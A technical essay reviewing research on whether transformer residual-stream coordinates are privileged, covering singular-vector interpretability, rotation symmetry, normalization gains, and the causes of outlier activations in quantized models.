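Millidge and Black also found that singular vectors gave more coherent word lists than individual neurons did. Neurons are the axes of the feed-forward layer's internal space, so this comparison doesn't test the axes of the residual stream. A test of the stream would rank tokens by their entries in a single channel and compare those lists with the ones from singular vectors. Without that test, the result shows that singular directions are often meaningful but leaves open whether individual channels are too.

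### From word lists to interventions

Later work relies less on word lists. *Beyond Components*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, gives every singular direction in GPT-2 small a multiplier between 0 and 1. It trains the multipliers, with the weights fixed, to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence while leaving as few directions active as possible. In most of the matrices, lowering a multiplier replaces that direction's normal input with input from an altered prompt.

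The three tasks are to work out which of two people receives something, to continue with a larger number, and to choose a pronoun.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, pruned / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Larger number | 95.2% | 0.23 | Not applicable | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is impressive, but the exact-match rate for the number task is poor. In one head that earlier work had linked to the recipient task, the seventh singular direction separated names (average activation +3.5) from action words (−4.4), and the 28th responded to names in general. The trained selection reproduced the model's predictions better than choosing the largest singular values did. The size of a singular value is therefore a poor guide to whether its direction matters for a particular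 task. This counts against relying on spectra, even if singular vectors are the right units.

The paper acknowledges that it has no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to meaningful subroutines. The experiment also cannot show whether other axes, such as the stored channels, would have worked just as well, because the multipliers can only strengthen or weaken singular directions.

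*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026) treats each singular pair in a feed-forward matrix as a detector that responds to an input pattern and an effector that determines the output. It measures how much each pair contributes directly to the model's predictions. Across the GPT-2 family, the method runs orders of magnitude faster than those that train an auxiliary model. The rotation argument applies to only part of this analysis, because a matrix that reads from the residual stream has its detectors in the stream but its effectors in neuron space, which does have a privileged basis.

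The most convincing intervention was on CLIP, an image model that places images and text in a shared space. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) use that space in *From Weights to Concepts* to label the singular vectors of CLIP's attention heads without any images. They studied the last four layers, with 16 heads per layer and 64 vectors per head, and described each vector as a combination of a few text concepts. The concepts for one vector included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".

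Gentile and colleagues then tested the labels on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on backgrounds that don't match their habitats. A language model picked out the vectors whose labels were about backgrounds, and the researchers set the corresponding singular values to zero. Overall accuracy rose from 73.5 to 82.7 percent, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.9 to 70.6 percent. Zeroing the same number of singular values at random lowered both figures slightly. Removing whole heads, as an earlier method did, gave 81.8 and 68.0 percent, so most of the gain was available without the SVD. Rescaling singular values to suit a classification task helped less, adding at most one percentage point on three datasets.

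The best practical argument for treating coordinates as arbitrary is that these methods find usable structure even though they depend little on the coordinates used to store the residual stream.

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, cut the matrices of Gemma-2-2B into blocks of adjacent columns and decomposed each block separately. They scored each direction by the share of the layer's actual output along it, minus the share along a random direction. For the attention output matrix in layer 6, directions from the blocks averaged 0.346 and singular vectors of the whole matrix averaged 0.097. Rotating the residual stream would change neither score, because the columns of that matrix are head dimensions rather than stream channels, so the difference is not evidence that the stream's coordinates are privileged.

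The score also favors blocks because it can count the same output more than once when directions from different blocks point almost the same way. Singular vectors of a single matrix are perpendicular, so their shares add up to at most 1. The default settings give eight directions for this matrix, and the shares of eight singular vectors cannot average more than 0.125.

### Why singular vectors might match features

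Most of this work assumes that singular vectors align with features, the directions a model uses to represent concepts. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) argues that this assumption lacked a sound justification and tries to provide one for the matrix Ω = W_QᵀW_K, which determines a head's attention scores.

A simplified version of the argument uses squared error. Let the columns f₁, …, f_N of a matrix F be the features, and suppose the head should produce a score of T_ij when feature i is in the query token and feature j is in the key token. The best Ω minimizes the sum of squared entries of FᵀΩF − T, which requires

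FFᵀΩFFᵀ = FTFᵀ.

If the features spread out evenly in all directions, then FFᵀ = cI for some number c, and Ω = FTFᵀ/c². When the head cares about only one pair, say T₁₂ = 1, this becomes

Ω = f₁f₂ᵀ/c².

This matrix has a single non-zero singular value, and its singular vectors point along f₁ and f₂. With several pairs, Ω is a sum of such matrices. This sum is a singular value decomposition only if the features on each side are perpendicular. Otherwise, the singular vectors are generally mixtures of features.

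Franco and colleagues prove a similar result for one pair and an approximate version for less evenly spread features. They also trained small models that learned the features and the head together. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs relevant to the head, all 40 relevant features aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the intended strength of each pair. Training had made the relevant features nearly perpendicular.

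The evidence from real models is less direct, because no one can observe the features themselves. If alignment holds, a few singular directions should account for a head's attention score, and Franco and colleagues found this in GPT-2 and Pythia. Their toy models also had no more features of interest than the head had dimensions.

This argument depends only on whether FFᵀ = cI and on the dot products between features, and rotating all the features together changes neither. The SVD can therefore recover features whether they lie along single channels or at any angle to them. This helps in finding features, but successful recovery is no evidence about whether they lie along single channels.

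### Are separately trained models rotated copies?

McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that rotations arise from training as well as from a researcher's deliberate changes, and that models trained from different random starting points end up computing the same function in randomly rotated bases.

The main test used nine Pythia-70m models, which have 512 channels and differ only in their random seeds. McCann ran the same text through each model and, at seven points in the stream, looked for the rotation R that best maps one model's activations onto another's. One model served as the reference for the other eight, giving 56 rotations.

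McCann then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each activation vector from a few learned directions, on the reference model. When applied directly to a model trained from another seed, the autoencoder explained between −211 and 75 percent of the variance, depending on the location. A negative figure means the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average. After rotation, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent.

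That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because a high score may mean only that the rotation aligned the main directions of variation. In a companion experiment on a tiny model trained on bracket sequences, a similar autoencoder explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance in Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. On stricter tests, the seeds resemble rotated copies only roughly. One such test is whether the same dictionary entries become active on the same tokens. In Pythia, that correlation rose from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, a real improvement but far from a match. In the tiny models, no rotation made the weights themselves match, even when combined with reordering the heads and neurons.

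McCann also claims that R is uniformly random, meaning every rotation is equally likely. Two statistics support this. The average distance between R and the identity matrix (the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries) was 31.99, and the predicted value was √(2 × 512) = 32.00. The eigenvalues of R, which all lie on the unit circle, were spread around it as evenly as those of random rotations. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves, gave a gap of 0.0027 and a p-value of 1.000.

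### Rotated or only reordered?

Alternatively, the models might have privileged bases made up of the same features, but with the channels in a different order and some signs flipped. R would then be a signed permutation, a matrix with exactly one nonzero entry, either 1 or −1, in each row and column. Channels would be highly meaningful within each model, even though channel 100 could represent different features in different models.

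Distance from the identity cannot detect this. For any orthogonal matrix,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a uniformly random rotation, that sum has mean 0 and variance 1. For a random signed permutation it also has mean 0 and variance 1, because on average one channel stays in place, with a random sign. Sums of 1, 0 and −1 give distances of 31.97, 32.00 and 32.03, so both kinds of matrix lie almost exactly 32 from the identity.

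The formula is informative when the distance is smaller. McCann found a distance of 16.81 between an early and a late checkpoint of a single Pythia run. This corresponds to an average diagonal entry of about 0.72, so channels largely kept their identity during that run, though not from one seed to another.

The eigenvalue test is no better, because a typical signed permutation would pass it easily. A signed permutation moves channels around in cycles, and a cycle of length k contributes k evenly spaced eigenvalues. A random permutation of 512 channels has about seven cycles, and therefore about seven such sets of eigenvalues, so the largest gap from a perfectly even distribution is below 7/512, or about 0.014. For a single matrix, McCann's test compares 512 eigenvalues with 5,120 reference values and rejects at the usual 5 percent level only if the gap is at least about 0.06. A p-value of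 1.000 is also a sign of low power, since the test assumes independent values and the eigenvalues of a random rotation are spaced much more evenly than independent values would be.

McCann reports one statistic that depends on the individual entries of R, its distance from the nearest permutation, which was 29.6. A pure reordering would give 0, and a reordering with half the signs flipped would give about 22.6. This rules out a mere renumbering of the whole stream.

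It does not rule out a few matching channels, such as the half-dozen outlier channels that Dettmers and colleagues found in larger models. If six channels of one model mapped one-to-one onto six channels of another and the rest were randomly rotated, the distance from the nearest permutation would fall by less than 0.2. McCann attributes the difference between 32 and 29.6 to the matching procedure, which finds some resemblance even in a random matrix, but McCann does not give a baseline figure for that effect.

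As a rough baseline, the largest entry in each row of a random rotation of 512 channels averages about 0.134. A permutation selects one entry per row, so the selected entries cannot average more than that, and the distance should be at least about 29.8. The reported value is slightly lower, as it would be if a few channels matched. But if the procedure could also flip signs, the bound drops to about 29.6 and most of the discrepancy disappears.

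Two simple measurements would be more informative, and McCann reports neither. One is the largest entry of R, which should be around 0.2 for a random rotation and close to 1 if any channel maps directly onto another. The other is the kurtosis of the entries, which for an orthogonal matrix with entries averaging about zero is approximately the sum of their fourth powers:

| Type of R (512 channels) | Distance from identity | Largest entry | Kurtosis of entries |
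|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random rotation | 32.0 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Six channels matched, the rest random | 32.0 | 1 | 9 |
| Random signed permutation | 32.0 | 1 | 512 |

Even a kurtosis of exactly 3 would not show that channels are arbitrary within each model. Models may represent far more features than they have channels, so two models trained from different seeds could align their channels with different features. The rotation between them might then look random even if both had a privileged basis. Comparing seeds shows only whether the models share a basis, so testing whether one model has a privileged basis requires comparing it with rotated copies of itself.

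### Possible rotations and typical ones

The 2021 argument shows that a model's function does not determine the orientation of its residual stream. It does not settle whether the stored weights are typical of the family of rotated models.

Suppose that, for some token, one channel of a 4,096-channel stream vector holds more than half of the vector's squared length. Rotating the model at random would not change its outputs, but the chance that any single channel would still hold more than half is less than one in 10⁶⁰⁰. The original model would therefore be a very rare exception among its rotated versions.

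The stored weights are typical of their rotated equivalents only if the process that produced them also treats all rotations alike. Initialization does this when the weights are drawn from independent Gaussians of equal variance. Training must do it too, which is doubtful if Elhage and colleagues (2023) were right that the Adam optimizer causes the residual stream's privileged basis.

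## The case that the architecture treats coordinates separately

Even before training starts, parts of a transformer handle channels or neurons one at a time. A commenter on Millidge and Black's 2022 post pointed out that the SVD treats a weight matrix as a map between two inner product spaces, so it accounts for lengths and angles but ignores any other structure. Normalization and activation functions both add structure that the SVD ignores.

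One way to measure the extra structure is by which rotations commute with an operation, meaning that rotating before the operation gives the same result as rotating after it. Every rotation commutes with dividing a vector by its length, but fewer commute with an operation that depends on individual coordinates.

### Normalization gains

Suppose a layer reads four channels through the identity matrix, after an RMSNorm with gains of 10, 1, 1 and 1. The layer responds ten times as strongly to channel 1 as to any other channel. But the singular values of the stored matrix are all 1, and its singular vectors don't identify channel 1 either, because any four perpendicular unit vectors are valid singular vectors of the identity.

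Folding the gains into the matrix gives a diagonal matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1. The special channel now affects the spectrum, but a matrix with no special channel can have the same spectrum. An example is I + 9vvᵀ with v = (½, ½, ½, ½), which has 3.25 in each diagonal position and 2.25 everywhere else, so all its columns have a norm of about 5.07. The spectrum shows that each matrix has one strong rank-one component, but only the top singular vector shows whether that component lies on channel 1 or on all four channels.

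A gain folded into a large matrix may not show up in the singular values. For a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with columns of norm 1, the upper edge of the spectrum is 2. A gain of 10 on one channel raises the top singular value to about 10.05, but a gain of 1.3 produces no outlier because it is below the threshold of 1.41. It is easier to look at the gains directly.

A more basic problem with the raw spectrum is that the split between gains and weights is arbitrary. Multiplying one channel's gain by 10 and dividing the matching column of every matrix that uses that gain by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the raw singular values. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, folds the gains by default for this reason. According to its *further comments* on model loading, it never makes sense to think of the gains and the next matrix as separate objects.

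If the gains do stay separate, they allow very few rotations. Let D be the diagonal matrix of gains. After a rotation R of the stream, the normalization step needs a new diagonal matrix D′ such that D′R = RD. Written out entry by entry, this is

D′ᵢ Rᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ Dⱼ.

Wherever Rᵢⱼ is not zero, D′ᵢ must equal Dⱼ. If all the gains differ, each row of R can have only one nonzero entry, so R is a signed permutation.

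In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves a version for whole networks. Two channels can mix only if their gains match in every normalization step that reads the stream. Sweeney checked five public models from the Llama, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families and found no such pair. With the gains kept separate, the 8.4-million-dimensional family of equivalent 4,096-channel models therefore shrinks to a finite set.

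However, the theorem concerns only whether the gains are exactly equal. Gains of 1.00 and 1.01 rule out mixing just as completely as gains of 1 and 10, and random gains would almost never match across dozens of layers. Sweeney's check shows that the gains distinguish the channels, but not how strongly. Experiments also suggest that unequal gains do not cause outlier channels.

### Mean subtraction

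LayerNorm's mean subtraction singles out the all-ones direction but no individual channel. In matrix form, it multiplies the stream by

M = I − 11ᵀ/d,

where 1 is the vector of d ones. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this special direction prevents LayerNorm from commuting with every rotation.

Reordering the channels leaves the all-ones direction unchanged, but flipping the signs of only some channels changes it. For example, M maps (5, 5, 5, 5) to zero but leaves (5, 5, −5, −5) unchanged. A network with LayerNorm and unequal gains therefore allows only reorderings and a sign flip of all channels at once.

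Sweeney found that allowed relabelings changed the outputs of seven real models by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its outputs by 105.8.

Mean subtraction also means that a singular value can be large without affecting the network. Once the gains and biases are folded, the vectors that reach the next matrix have entries that sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every weight in a row of that matrix doesn't change the output.

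A feed-forward input matrix in GPT-2 medium is 4,096 by 1,024. If its weights were random with a standard deviation of 0.02, its largest singular value would be about 0.02 × (64 + 32) = 1.92. Adding 0.01 to every weight adds a rank-one matrix with singular value 0.01 × √(4,096 × 1,024) = 20.48, which raises the largest singular value to about 20.5. Compared with the random-matrix baseline, this looks like strong learned structure. But the added matrix only affects input along the all-ones direction, which the layer never receives, so the layer's function is unchanged.

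### Neurons have their own basis

A simple feed-forward layer computes W_out σ(W_in x), where σ acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the residual stream changes only the side of each matrix that connects to the stream, so every neuron still receives the same input.

Rotating the neuron side is different. Suppose there are two channels and two neurons, σ is ReLU, the output matrix is the identity, and the input matrix W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Let Q be the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Then QW has rows (1.2, −0.8) and (1.6, 0.6). Its singular values are still 2 and 1, and its right singular vectors still lie along the two channels, but the neurons now give different results.

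| Input | Neurons after ReLU, using W | Neurons after ReLU, using QW |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.6) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |

No new output matrix can restore the original outputs. Such a matrix would have to map (0.8, 0) to zero to give the original result for (0, −1), so its weights on the first neuron would all be zero. The outputs for the other two inputs would then depend only on the second neuron and point in the same direction, but the original outputs, (0, 1) and (2, 0), are perpendicular.

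Rotating the neurons of a feed-forward layer changes its input matrix from W to QW but leaves the stream-side singular vectors the same. Millidge and Black's word lists describe which directions the layer reads, so they would not change either, even though the rotation would break the layer.

Swapping neurons doesn't change the layer's function. Neither does doubling one neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Rescaling the second neuron of W this way changes the singular values from 2 and 1 to 2 and 2, even though the function stays the same. In the gated layers of the Llama models, the same rescaling works on rows of the up matrix and the matching columns of the down matrix. Rotating the neurons, by contrast, preserves the singular values even when it changes the function.

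For some networks, the function the network computes determines its neuron basis. Sweeney cites a 1992 theorem by Sussmann about networks with a single hidden layer of tanh neurons and no redundant neurons. Any two such networks that compute the same function have the same neurons, apart from their order and signs.

Many current models, including Llama, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed, so mixing coordinates from different pairs would generally change the attention scores. The 2021 statement by Elhage and colleagues that queries and keys have no privileged basis therefore needs qualifying for these models, although applying the same rotation to queries and keys within a single pair still leaves the scores unchanged.

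### Folding the gains and the mean away

Someone who considers the stream's coordinates arbitrary can reply that gains and mean subtraction are both linear, so neighboring matrices can absorb them. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, give a procedure for doing this to a network with LayerNorm:

- Multiply the embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream by M. The stream's mean is then always zero, so subtracting it has no effect.
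- Fold the gains into every matrix that reads from the stream, including the unembedding.

The biases need similar adjustments. Only the division by length remains, so any rotation of the whole stream leaves the outputs exactly the same, as Ashkboos and colleagues prove.

After this, the all-ones direction is special only because the stream has no component along it. Rotating the stream by R moves that direction to R1, which can lie at any angle to the new axes.

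*SliceGPT* uses this freedom to compress models. It rotates the stream so that its axes follow the main directions of variation in the activations. This rotation does not change the model's output. It then deletes the channels that vary least, which leaves an approximation of the original model. Removing up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama 2 70B preserved 99 percent of its performance on a set of tasks.

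The same kind of rotation works in a model with extreme outlier channels. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (Shashank, 2026) applied it to t5-small, a translation model with 60 million parameters. In one encoder layer, the largest value in any channel was about 9,531, while the median channel peaked at about 72. After folding the gains, Shashank used a randomized Hadamard matrix, as in *QuaRot*, to spread the outliers over all channels.

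The reply is correct for the residual stream in a network with RMSNorm before each layer. The gains break the rotation symmetry of the stored model only because they are stored separately from the weight matrices. Once they are folded into those matrices, no operation in the architecture distinguishes one stream channel from another, so any special treatment of a channel must come from the values of the weights. The commenter's objection still holds for the neuron side of a feed-forward matrix, because folding cannot remove the activation function.

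Sweeney accepts that folding restores every rotation, but has a practical reason for keeping the gains separate. Researchers often save lists of important channels, or small trained additions to a model, and want to use them with a relabeled copy. A signed permutation maps a list of ten channels to another ten, whereas a general rotation spreads each channel over the entire stream.

In one test, Sweeney relabeled the channels of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with sign flips, and transferred a small add-on trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. The add-on's accuracy was 94.4 percent when the transfer included the sign flips and 52.3 percent when it did not. Channel numbers can therefore be useful within one stored version of a model even if they have no meaning outside it.

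### What folding cannot absorb

Exact rotation symmetry requires exact arithmetic, among other conditions that real models do not always meet. The chip that Shashank designed stores activations as 8-bit integers, with one scale for a whole array. When the largest value was 9,531, adjacent integers represented values about 75 apart, more than the median channel's peak of 72. Most channels then rounded to zero or to a single step, and the model's output was incoherent.

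After the rotation, the signal-to-noise ratio in the encoder's stream improved by about 11 decibels, or roughly two more bits of precision. The chip's translations then matched the full-precision model's token for token on five of ten test sentences and differed slightly on the rest. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the axes, and no weight matrix can cancel that dependence. The choice of coordinates can therefore matter a great deal in low-precision arithmetic even if it doesn't change the exact function.

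Whether the residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's output also depends on where normalization happens. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos et al.) assumes that normalization comes before each layer, where the gains can be absorbed into the adjacent weight matrix. Gemma 2 also normalizes each layer's output just before adding it to the stream, with no matrix between those gains and the stream. Moving the gains back into the output matrix would change the length that RMSNorm divides by, so a general rotation would require an extra matrix that the architecture does not have.

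The unembedding can also be an obstacle to rotating the residual stream. In many models it is tied to the embedding, so one matrix does both jobs. Rotating the whole stream is compatible with tying because it rotates both in the same way. But a rotation inserted halfway through the network would require rotating only the unembedding, which tying prevents. If the unembedding is frozen, it cannot be rotated at all.

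*Off-Axis, On Purpose* tested rotations of this kind in 12-layer models with tied embeddings. Some models had a signed permutation at the halfway point and others a dense random rotation, both fixed before training. To measure how well per-channel adjustments could absorb each one, the study fitted the best such correction on an ordinary trained model. With LayerNorm, the relative error was 0.05 for the signed permutation and 0.34 for the dense rotation. With RMSNorm, the errors were 0.002 and 0.33. This fits Sweeney's theorem, since independent sign flips are harmless under RMSNorm but not under LayerNorm.

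Training produced usable models with both kinds of rotation, in all nine runs with a signed permutation and seven of eight with a dense rotation. These models averaged 0.260 and 0.257, respectively, on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Per-channel operations make a dense rotation harder to undo, but training adjusted the weights to compensate with little or no loss of quality.

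### Which matrix to decompose

Folding also affects the SVD's results in practice. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter* documents a tool that computes singular vectors for the matrices Millidge and Black studied, and warns that the library's default settings do not reproduce their original post very well.

The page does not give a reason, but the most likely one is that the library modifies a model's weights when it loads them. It makes these relevant changes to a model with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2.

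| Matrix | Default changes |
|---|---|
| Value, feed-forward input | Fold in the gains, then remove the all-ones component on the stream side |
| Attention output, feed-forward output | Remove the all-ones component on the stream side |
| Unembedding | Fold in the final gains, then subtract the average token vector |

Millidge and Black ignored LayerNorm when they described how the feed-forward input matrix reads the stream. For an attention head, the tool's default settings replace the product W_OW_V with

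MW_OW_VDM,

where D contains the gains. Neither D nor M is generally a rotation, so both the singular values and the singular vectors can change. The model's outputs do not.

The word lists can change even if a singular vector stays the same. Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the unembedding contains two tokens, "ice" at (1, 0) and "fire" at (0, 1). Their scores are 0.6 and 0.8, so "fire" comes first. Folding final gains of 2 and 1 into the unembedding changes the scores to 1.2 and 0.8, so "ice" comes first. Subtracting the average token vector shifts every token's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order.

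Users can turn folding off when they load a model. Models with RMSNorm need different settings because they do not subtract the mean and can use the all-ones direction. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should disable centering and bias folding for these models.

TransformerLens also includes a warning that the tool's results vary between devices because of numerical instability. If two singular values are nearly equal, small rounding differences can mix their singular vectors. In the four-channel example, folding the gains aligns the top singular vector with channel 1, but the other three singular values are still equal, so their vectors remain arbitrary.

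The folded and centered matrix is better for understanding what a layer does. It describes the layer's effect on the normalized stream, does not depend on how the model divides a multiplier between gains and weights, and leaves out directions that never reach the layer. This does not make the original word lists wrong, but Millidge and Black's estimate of how many directions are interpretable is for the raw weights and may not hold for the folded ones.

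## The case that outlier coordinates come from large singular values

*S2D* (Selective Spectral Decay) argues that the root cause of outlier coordinates is uncontrolled growth in the largest singular values of a model's weight matrices.

### From singular values to outliers

The main evidence comes from three vision models with the same architecture. From CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, pre-training becomes more extensive and the feed-forward outliers become more extreme.

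The theoretical argument is a bound. If a layer computes y = Wx and s₁ is the largest singular value of W, then

‖y‖ ≤ s₁‖x‖.

A layer therefore needs a large singular value to turn an input of ordinary length into a very long output.

To find out which singular terms produce a particular outlier, *S2D* introduces the principal component dominance ratio (PCDR). The output of neuron i is a sum of contributions s_r u_ir (v_r·x), where u_ir is the i-th entry of the singular vector u_r. The ratio is the share that comes from the k largest terms, ignoring signs:

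PCDR_k = Σ_{r≤k} |s_r u_ir (v_r·x)| ÷ Σ_r |s_r u_ir (v_r·x)|.

These values are for the largest activation in each of nine feed-forward layers. If all 768 terms of a matrix contributed equally, PCDR₁ would be about 0.001.

| Model | Layer | Largest singular value | PCDR₁ | PCDR₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1 | 3.78 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 5 | 3.06 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| CLIP | 9 | 4.81 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
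| SigLIP | 1 | 3.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| SigLIP | 5 | 4.86 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| SigLIP | 9 | 7.59 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| SigLIP2 | 1 | 4.53 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 10.8 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| SigLIP2 | 9 | 8.19 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

In layer 9, the top three terms supply 19 percent of the largest activation in CLIP and 99 percent in SigLIP2. The size of the top singular value predicts this share (PCDR₃) poorly. Layer 9 of SigLIP has a top singular value almost as large as SigLIP2's, but its share is only 14 percent. Layer 9 of CLIP and layer 5 of SigLIP have nearly equal top singular values, but their shares are 19 and 89 percent. In layer 5 of SigLIP, the top term supplies just 3 percent of the largest activation, so nearly all of the 89 percent comes from the second and third terms.

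### Shrinking the largest singular values

*S2D* then tests the explanation by penalizing the top singular values during fine-tuning. Every 100 steps, it computes the SVD of each layer's weights and identifies the layers where three or fewer terms reach a PCDR of 0.95. In those layers, it penalizes the cubes of the top singular values, whereas ordinary weight decay penalizes the squares of all of them.

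The benefit appears after quantization, which stores numbers at low precision. With 4-bit weights and activations, the penalty raised SigLIP2's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, from 65.6 to 73.0 percent. At a higher image resolution, accuracy rose from 58.6 to 68.1 percent. Full-precision accuracy stayed at about 85 percent. These gains are for the best of three quantization methods. With the other two, 4-bit accuracy changed by −0.4 to +4.0 points.

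The following table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning under the penalty. DINOv3 is another vision model.

| Model and layer | Largest singular value | Largest activation | PCDR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, layer 5 | 10.4 → 3.2 | 176 → 60 | 0.91 → 0.46 |
| SigLIP2, layer 9 | 7.9 → 4.0 | 1,166 → 615 | 0.77 → 0.09 |
| DINOv3, layer 2 | 37.3 → 17.9 | 1,048 → 440 | 0.47 → 0.11 |
| DINOv3, layer 4 | 8.7 → 3.8 | 116 → 68 | 0.45 → 0.22 |

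In all four layers, the largest activation falls by roughly the same factor as the largest singular value. This is good evidence that large singular values help make outliers large.

Layer 9 of SigLIP2 is harder to explain. After the penalty, its largest activation is still 615, but the top term supplies only 9 percent of it. An outlier can therefore occur without a dominant top term, although the second or third term may supply much of the rest of this activation.

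The weight matrix in that layer also cannot by itself account for the original outlier. A LayerNorm with gains of 1 and no biases would produce a 768-channel vector of length √768, or about 27.7. The matrix's largest singular value is 7.9, so no output could exceed about 218. The activation of 1,166 is more than five times that, so the gains or biases, which the stored matrix's singular values do not reflect, must make up the difference.

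### Size and location are separate

The bound limits the length of the output but not how unevenly that length is spread across neurons. Suppose the largest singular value is 8 and an input along v₁ has length 20. The output then has length 160, the maximum the bound allows, whatever the direction of u₁. If u₁ lies on a single neuron, that neuron's output is 160. If u₁ has equal-sized entries on 3,072 neurons, each neuron's output has magnitude about 2.9 and there is no outlier.

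For a single singular term, the output is s(v·x)u. Its energy, or squared length, is s²(v·x)², and the share of that energy on neuron i is uᵢ². Halving s halves every output and leaves the shares unchanged. Rotating u changes the shares and leaves the energy unchanged. *S2D* therefore needs evidence for two separate claims:

- A dominant singular term supplies the energy of an outlier. The ratios and the intervention support this, at least in some layers.
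- The size of the singular value explains why the energy lands on one coordinate. Neither the bound nor the intervention shows this.

PCDR seems to fill the gap only because its formula includes u_ir, which depends on the output coordinates, so it is not a property of the singular spectrum. For the earlier two-channel matrix with singular values 10 and 5, and the input (1, 0), the two terms contribute 4.8 and 2.4 to the first output, so PCDR₁ is 0.67. Rotating the outputs so that u₁ lies along the first axis makes that output come entirely from the top term. This raises PCDR₁ to 1 but leaves the singular values at 10 and 5.

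A high ratio does not require an unusually large singular value either. In a diagonal matrix with entries 1.01, 1, 1 and 1, the first output has a PCDR₁ of 1. A high ratio also does not show that the top singular vector is localized. If s₁ is far larger than the other singular values and u₁ is spread evenly across the neurons, PCDR₁ can be close to 1 for every neuron, with no neuron standing out. Checking for localization requires the squared entry of u₁ at the outlier neuron, which *S2D* does not report.

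The success of the penalty doesn't settle the question, because an outlier needs both energy and localization, and weakening a localized term makes the outlier less prominent whatever caused the localization. If a localized term adds 160 to one neuron, and the other outputs have a total length of 20 spread over 3,072 neurons, that neuron holds about 98 percent of the squared length. If the term shrinks to 10, the share drops to about 20 percent, even though u₁ is just as localized.

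One of the paper's comparisons suggests that coordinates matter to the method. Regularizing the spectrum without using PCDR to choose targets reduced 4-bit accuracy to 40.1 percent, from 65.6 percent with no spectral penalty. This version also applied the penalty much more widely, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordinates, but it does show that shrinking singular values everywhere is not enough.

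Another limitation is that *S2D* measures activations at the output of the first feed-forward matrix, not in the residual stream. These activations belong to neurons, which have their own privileged basis. Rotating the stream would change neither these outputs nor the PCDR values, so the experiments provide little evidence about why a stream channel becomes an outlier.

*S2D* describes rotation methods as complementary to its own method, because rotations redistribute large activations while its penalty suppresses them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that singular values fully explain outlier coordinates.

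### More evidence about size

Other experiments support the claim about energy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) limited the singular values of the weight matrices throughout training. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the paper's 145-million-parameter model was 160, compared with 148,480 in a standard model of similar accuracy.

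That is a more than 900-fold reduction, but the constrained model also had no layer normalization and used modified attention and residual connections, so the singular values may not account for all of it. The largest activation also does not show how evenly the rest of the vector is spread over its channels.

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, link large singular terms more directly to the stream. They studied tokens whose stream vectors become extremely long, and approximated each layer by a single matrix to predict the direction of those vectors. In LLaMA2-7B, the top left singular vector of layer 2 was within about 6 degrees of the observed direction, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be almost perpendicular. The feed-forward step in that layer increased the average length of initial tokens' vectors from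 3.5 to 932.

This is strong evidence that one singular term can produce the energy. But it depends on the singular vector as well as the singular value, and the 6-degree angle would be the same in a rotated model. Wang and colleagues deliberately analyze the whole vector instead of individual channels.

Their results do explain why the same coordinates stay extreme through many layers. Layers 3 to 30 barely alter the long vectors, so any coordinate that layer 2 makes large stays large. The results don't show why layer 2 writes mostly to a few coordinates. Wang and colleagues describe the root cause of the long tokens as an open question.

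### Large values in activation matrices

The same argument appears in work on activation matrices, which have one row per token and one column per channel. In *Metis*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined weights, activations and gradients from an 8-billion-parameter model. Removing the top 128 of 4,096 singular terms made the range of the entries in the remaining matrix 10 to 100 times narrower. They conclude that the uneven spectrum directly causes the wide ranges.

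Unlike *S2D*, *Metis* also compares the singular vectors. Their entries have similar distributions, all much narrower than the distribution of the matrix's entries. This does not establish that the singular values alone explain the matrix's wide range, because any unit vector with 4,096 entries has a root mean square entry of 1/64, so similar widths are almost guaranteed. A single entry of 0.7 would account for about half of a vector's squared length but add only one point to a histogram of 4,096. The comparison also plots the left singular vectors, which for an activation matrix have one entry per token and so contain no information about which channels are large.

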